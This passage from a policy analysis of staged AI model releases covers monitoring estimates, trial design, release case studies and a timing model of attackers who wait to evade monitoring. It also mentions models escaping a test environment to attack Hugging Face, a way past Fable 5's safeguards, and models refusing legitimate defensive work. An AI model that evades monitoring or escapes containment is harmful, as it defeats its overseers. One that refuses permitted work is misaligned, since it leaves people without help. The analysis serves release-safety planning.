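Developers could estimate the number of abusive accounts the way ecologists estimate the size of animal populations, by comparing two separate samples. Suppose a developer's monitoring finds 60 abusive accounts, victims and security firms report 30, and 10 are on both lists. Monitoring caught a third of the accounts that outsiders reported. If the two lists are independent, it also caught about a third of all abusive accounts, so there are about 180 in total. The lists contain 80 different accounts, which leaves about 100 that nobody has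 found. The true number is probably higher, because people who are good at hiding tend to avoid both lists.

A developer could also ask testers to imitate misuse from ordinary accounts and count how many of the testers its monitoring catches. This would directly estimate q, the chance of catching a harmful model, for the kinds of misuse that testers can imitate.

Outsiders rarely have the data for such estimates. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 index used new criteria and included some companies for the first time. The use and effects of models after release were among the areas where companies disclosed least, so there is little reason to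 expect that outsiders could check how well a developer's monitoring works.

### First users who differ from later ones

Vetting users makes a trial safer but less informative. Suppose one in 1,000 members of the public would misuse a harmful model in a way the developer notices, but only one in 100,000 vetted users would. The developer then has a 63% chance of seeing misuse if the first tranche is 1,000 members of the public, compared with 1% if it is 1,000 vetted users.

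If the developer starts with a 20% probability that the model is harmful, a trial with no incidents lowers it to about 8% when the users are the public, but only to 19.8% when they are vetted. A developer who treats these results alike will be far too confident when widening access after a vetted trial.

The first group of users can reveal real misuse only if it includes people who would misuse the model. A random sample of the public, like the early users in Apple's phased releases, would include attackers in their usual proportion. Releasing to such a sample is acceptable when the worst early user can do limited damage. If the model could help a single user cause a disaster, the developer has to rely on people hired to attack it. They can show what misuse is possible but not how many others will attempt it.

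### Attackers who wait

In the network model, links are live at random, regardless of the planner's choices. But attackers can choose when to act, and a staged release gives them a reason to wait.

Suppose an attacker already has access in the first stage. Attacking now is worth a, and attacking after the release has widened is worth b. If the attacker acts now, the developer notices with probability d and cancels the wider release. An attacker who acts now and tries again later can therefore expect a + (1 − d)b, while one who waits gets b. Acting now is better only if

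a > d × b.

If the later attack is worth three times as much as the early one, the attacker acts early only when d is below one third. If better monitoring raises d above one third, the attacker waits, and the developer may mistake the lack of early attacks for safety. The later stages would then be worse than the early ones, which is the pattern under which Li and colleagues' rollout algorithm failed to control risk.

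Waiting to attack until the release widens makes sense for a disciplined group with a single plan, such as an intelligence agency. It makes less sense for ordinary criminals, because one who waits gains nothing if another alerts the developer. Waiting is also less attractive if the developer keeps monitoring and can still withdraw access after the release has widened, since a later attack then carries a similar risk. The argument is theoretical, and evidence for it would be hard to find, because an attacker who waits leaves nothing to detect.

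### Harm that appears only at scale

Some harm depends on tools that other people build after a release. Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* reports that people who used it to make sexual images without consent mostly targeted celebrities at first. DreamBooth, a technique that came out in September 2022, teaches a model what a particular person looks like from three to five pictures. Others then built apps that needed no technical skill. In September 2023, the websites of 34 providers of nonconsensual sexual images had more than 24 million visitors.

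A small trial in August 2022 could not have revealed abuse that relied on a technique from September. The harm also did not grow in proportion to the number of people who downloaded the weights, because a few dozen services made the abuse available to millions. A US hotline for child exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, although these include other forms of exploitation, and some of the rise may reflect better reporting.

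*Video Deepfake Abuse* found no evidence of similar abuse on a large scale with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. But OpenAI had also filtered sexual content out of the training data, so hosting may explain only part of the difference.

Suppose the two-tranche example involves this kind of harm. A harmful model is worth +1 while only one tranche has it, the same as a harmless model, but causes a total loss of 6 once both tranches have it. Observing the first tranche then doesn't reveal whether the model is harmful. Without withdrawing access, the best plan is to open one tranche and stop, which is worth 1.0, compared with 0.4 for opening both. A permanent limit on access protects against this harm, but widening access after good early results does not. If the developer could withdraw access quickly enough to keep the total loss to 2, opening both tranches would be worth 1.2,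 more than stopping at one.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the last step that counts

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its apps and developer interface on 23 October 2026. The same day, it promised the full weights "by Nov 4" in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company kept to that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were available on Hugging Face.

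The 12 days when the model was only available hosted resembled a staged release, but announcing the date for the weights at the start made the plan look more like a commitment. Moonshot AI may have been willing to postpone releasing the weights if something alarming had turned up. But anyone planning serious misuse had good reason to avoid its servers, because an unmonitored copy would be available within two weeks. The hosted version also couldn't show what people would do once they could retrain the model themselves.

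Moonshot AI took its main precaution before either step, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so removing the material eliminated only about a sixth of the increase.

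DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. If that score is a fair guide, K3.1 Pro gave attackers little they could not already download. Tse and colleagues recommend such comparisons, but warn that small increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up over successive releases. The last version of GPT-2 also looked safe when compared with the one before it.

Tse and colleagues say that removing dangerous material from training data is among the most durable protections for open weights, because retraining can't simply reactivate a skill that a model never learned. The best evidence for this comes from pretraining, so it applies only loosely to K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of K3. K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, which makes retraining it too expensive for most attackers, but one well-equipped group could add the missing skills and publish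 the result for everyone else.

Moonshot AI could not withdraw its K3 model after publishing the weights in July. On 27 July, the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers (Willison, 2026). Even if all seven agreed to stop, private copies would remain.

### Better ways to stage an open release

The stage just before publishing weights is the most valuable one to observe, because it is the developer's last chance to withhold them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a path from limited access through an interface to monitored general access and possibly to open weights. In between, users could retrain the model on the company's servers. The company could then see some of the modifications people want to make and revoke access if the modifications were dangerous. This stage also allows more misuse than an ordinary interface.

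Thinking Machines sells a retraining service of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. But the stage fills the gap left by Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted days. The company also wants vetted researchers to examine a model's internal workings before its general release, since open weights would let attackers do the same. It treats open weights as one possible outcome. Each step depends on the evidence from the last, but the company has not yet specified what evidence would justify or stop a step. When it decided to publish the weights of its own model Inkling, it relied mainly on tests. In one of them, it retrained the model to comply with harmful requests and checked whether this made it more dangerous.

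Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models of intermediate risk, and no release for models above their highest risk threshold. Their example of staged release is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered it more widely through an interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own release. Still, tying publication to completed evaluations rather than a calendar date at least allows the evaluations to delay it.

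These proposals treat hosted access as the reversible stage, but after access is withdrawn, users keep the exploits they have written and the data they have stolen. A competitor can also train its own model on a hosted model's answers (distillation). Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science policy office, accused Moonshot AI of doing this secretly and on a large scale with Anthropic's Fable. If the accusation is true, Anthropic could switch off Fable, but some of its abilities would remain in a model that nobody can switch off.

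### Would good testing make staging unnecessary?

Staged release may seem unnecessary if tests find every dangerous ability before launch and safeguards stop misuse as it happens, because there would be no problems left to find in a limited first release. Many new models are also only slightly better than the last, so the previous model's users have in effect been the first group given access.

The two-tranche example supports this argument, provided that the tests really are good. Suppose an internal test catches a harmful model with probability p, and the first tranche exposes one that the test missed with probability q. Compared with testing alone, staging then adds

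0.6 × q × (1 − p).

With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, staging adds only 0.03, and a delay that reduced the second tranche's value by 4% would cancel that gain. With p at 0.3, staging adds 0.21, and a delay would have to reduce the second tranche's value by about a third to cancel it.

Events in 2026 suggest that p is not close to 1. Amazon's researchers found a narrow way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, and OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face.

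The formula assumes that testing and observation fail independently. Observing real use helps most with harm that testers didn't think of. But a skilled attacker who hides may escape both, and then staging adds less than the formula suggests.

The point about small improvements applies to many upgrades but not to Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3 solved a third of Moonshot AI's hacking tasks and K3.1 Pro solved four fifths, so three months of experience with K3 was weak evidence about its successor.

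### Defenders left outside while rivals catch up

Restricting access can also push people towards less safe options. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that without a supervised alternative, restrictions lead people to use unapproved tools, private machines and providers in other countries, where there is less oversight. Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

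The survey is good evidence that people get round bans at work, but weaker evidence about staged releases. An employee breaking an office rule can switch to another public model, whereas an organisation without access to Mythos Preview in April could not easily find an equally strong model elsewhere. A more relevant case is Hugging Face's switch to a Chinese open model in July, after Anthropic's models refused to help.

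Gomes expects less of this displacement when restrictions come with supervised access, such as monitored cloud services at subsidised prices. Anthropic's scanning tool and OpenAI's programmes for defenders offer this kind of access. The objection therefore applies most to slow vetting and safeguards that refuse legitimate work, and less to a release that gives defenders monitored access quickly and makes only the general public wait.

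How soon rivals catch up depends on the ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes that models become more open only as developers demonstrate their safety, estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months. In July, Kimi K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but its cyber abilities were far behind in a British test, according to The Decoder. A developer judging its lead by those benchmarks would have wrongly thought that restricting cyber access no longer achieved anything. By October, K3.1 Pro had narrowed that lead, although Moonshot AI still considered it behind the best closed models.

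A short lead over rivals limits how much harm a developer can prevent and how long it can usefully wait for usage data. Suppose a model's benefits and harms would be spread evenly over two years, and a rival publishes an equally strong open model after six months. The option to stop the second tranche is then worth at most 0.15 instead of 0.6, a quarter as much. Waiting also uses up some of the six months in which the developer's decision matters. If the first tranche is certain to expose a harmful model, waiting is better than an immediate full launch only if the evidence arrives within four and a half months. If the chance of exposing it is one half, the limit is about three and a half months.
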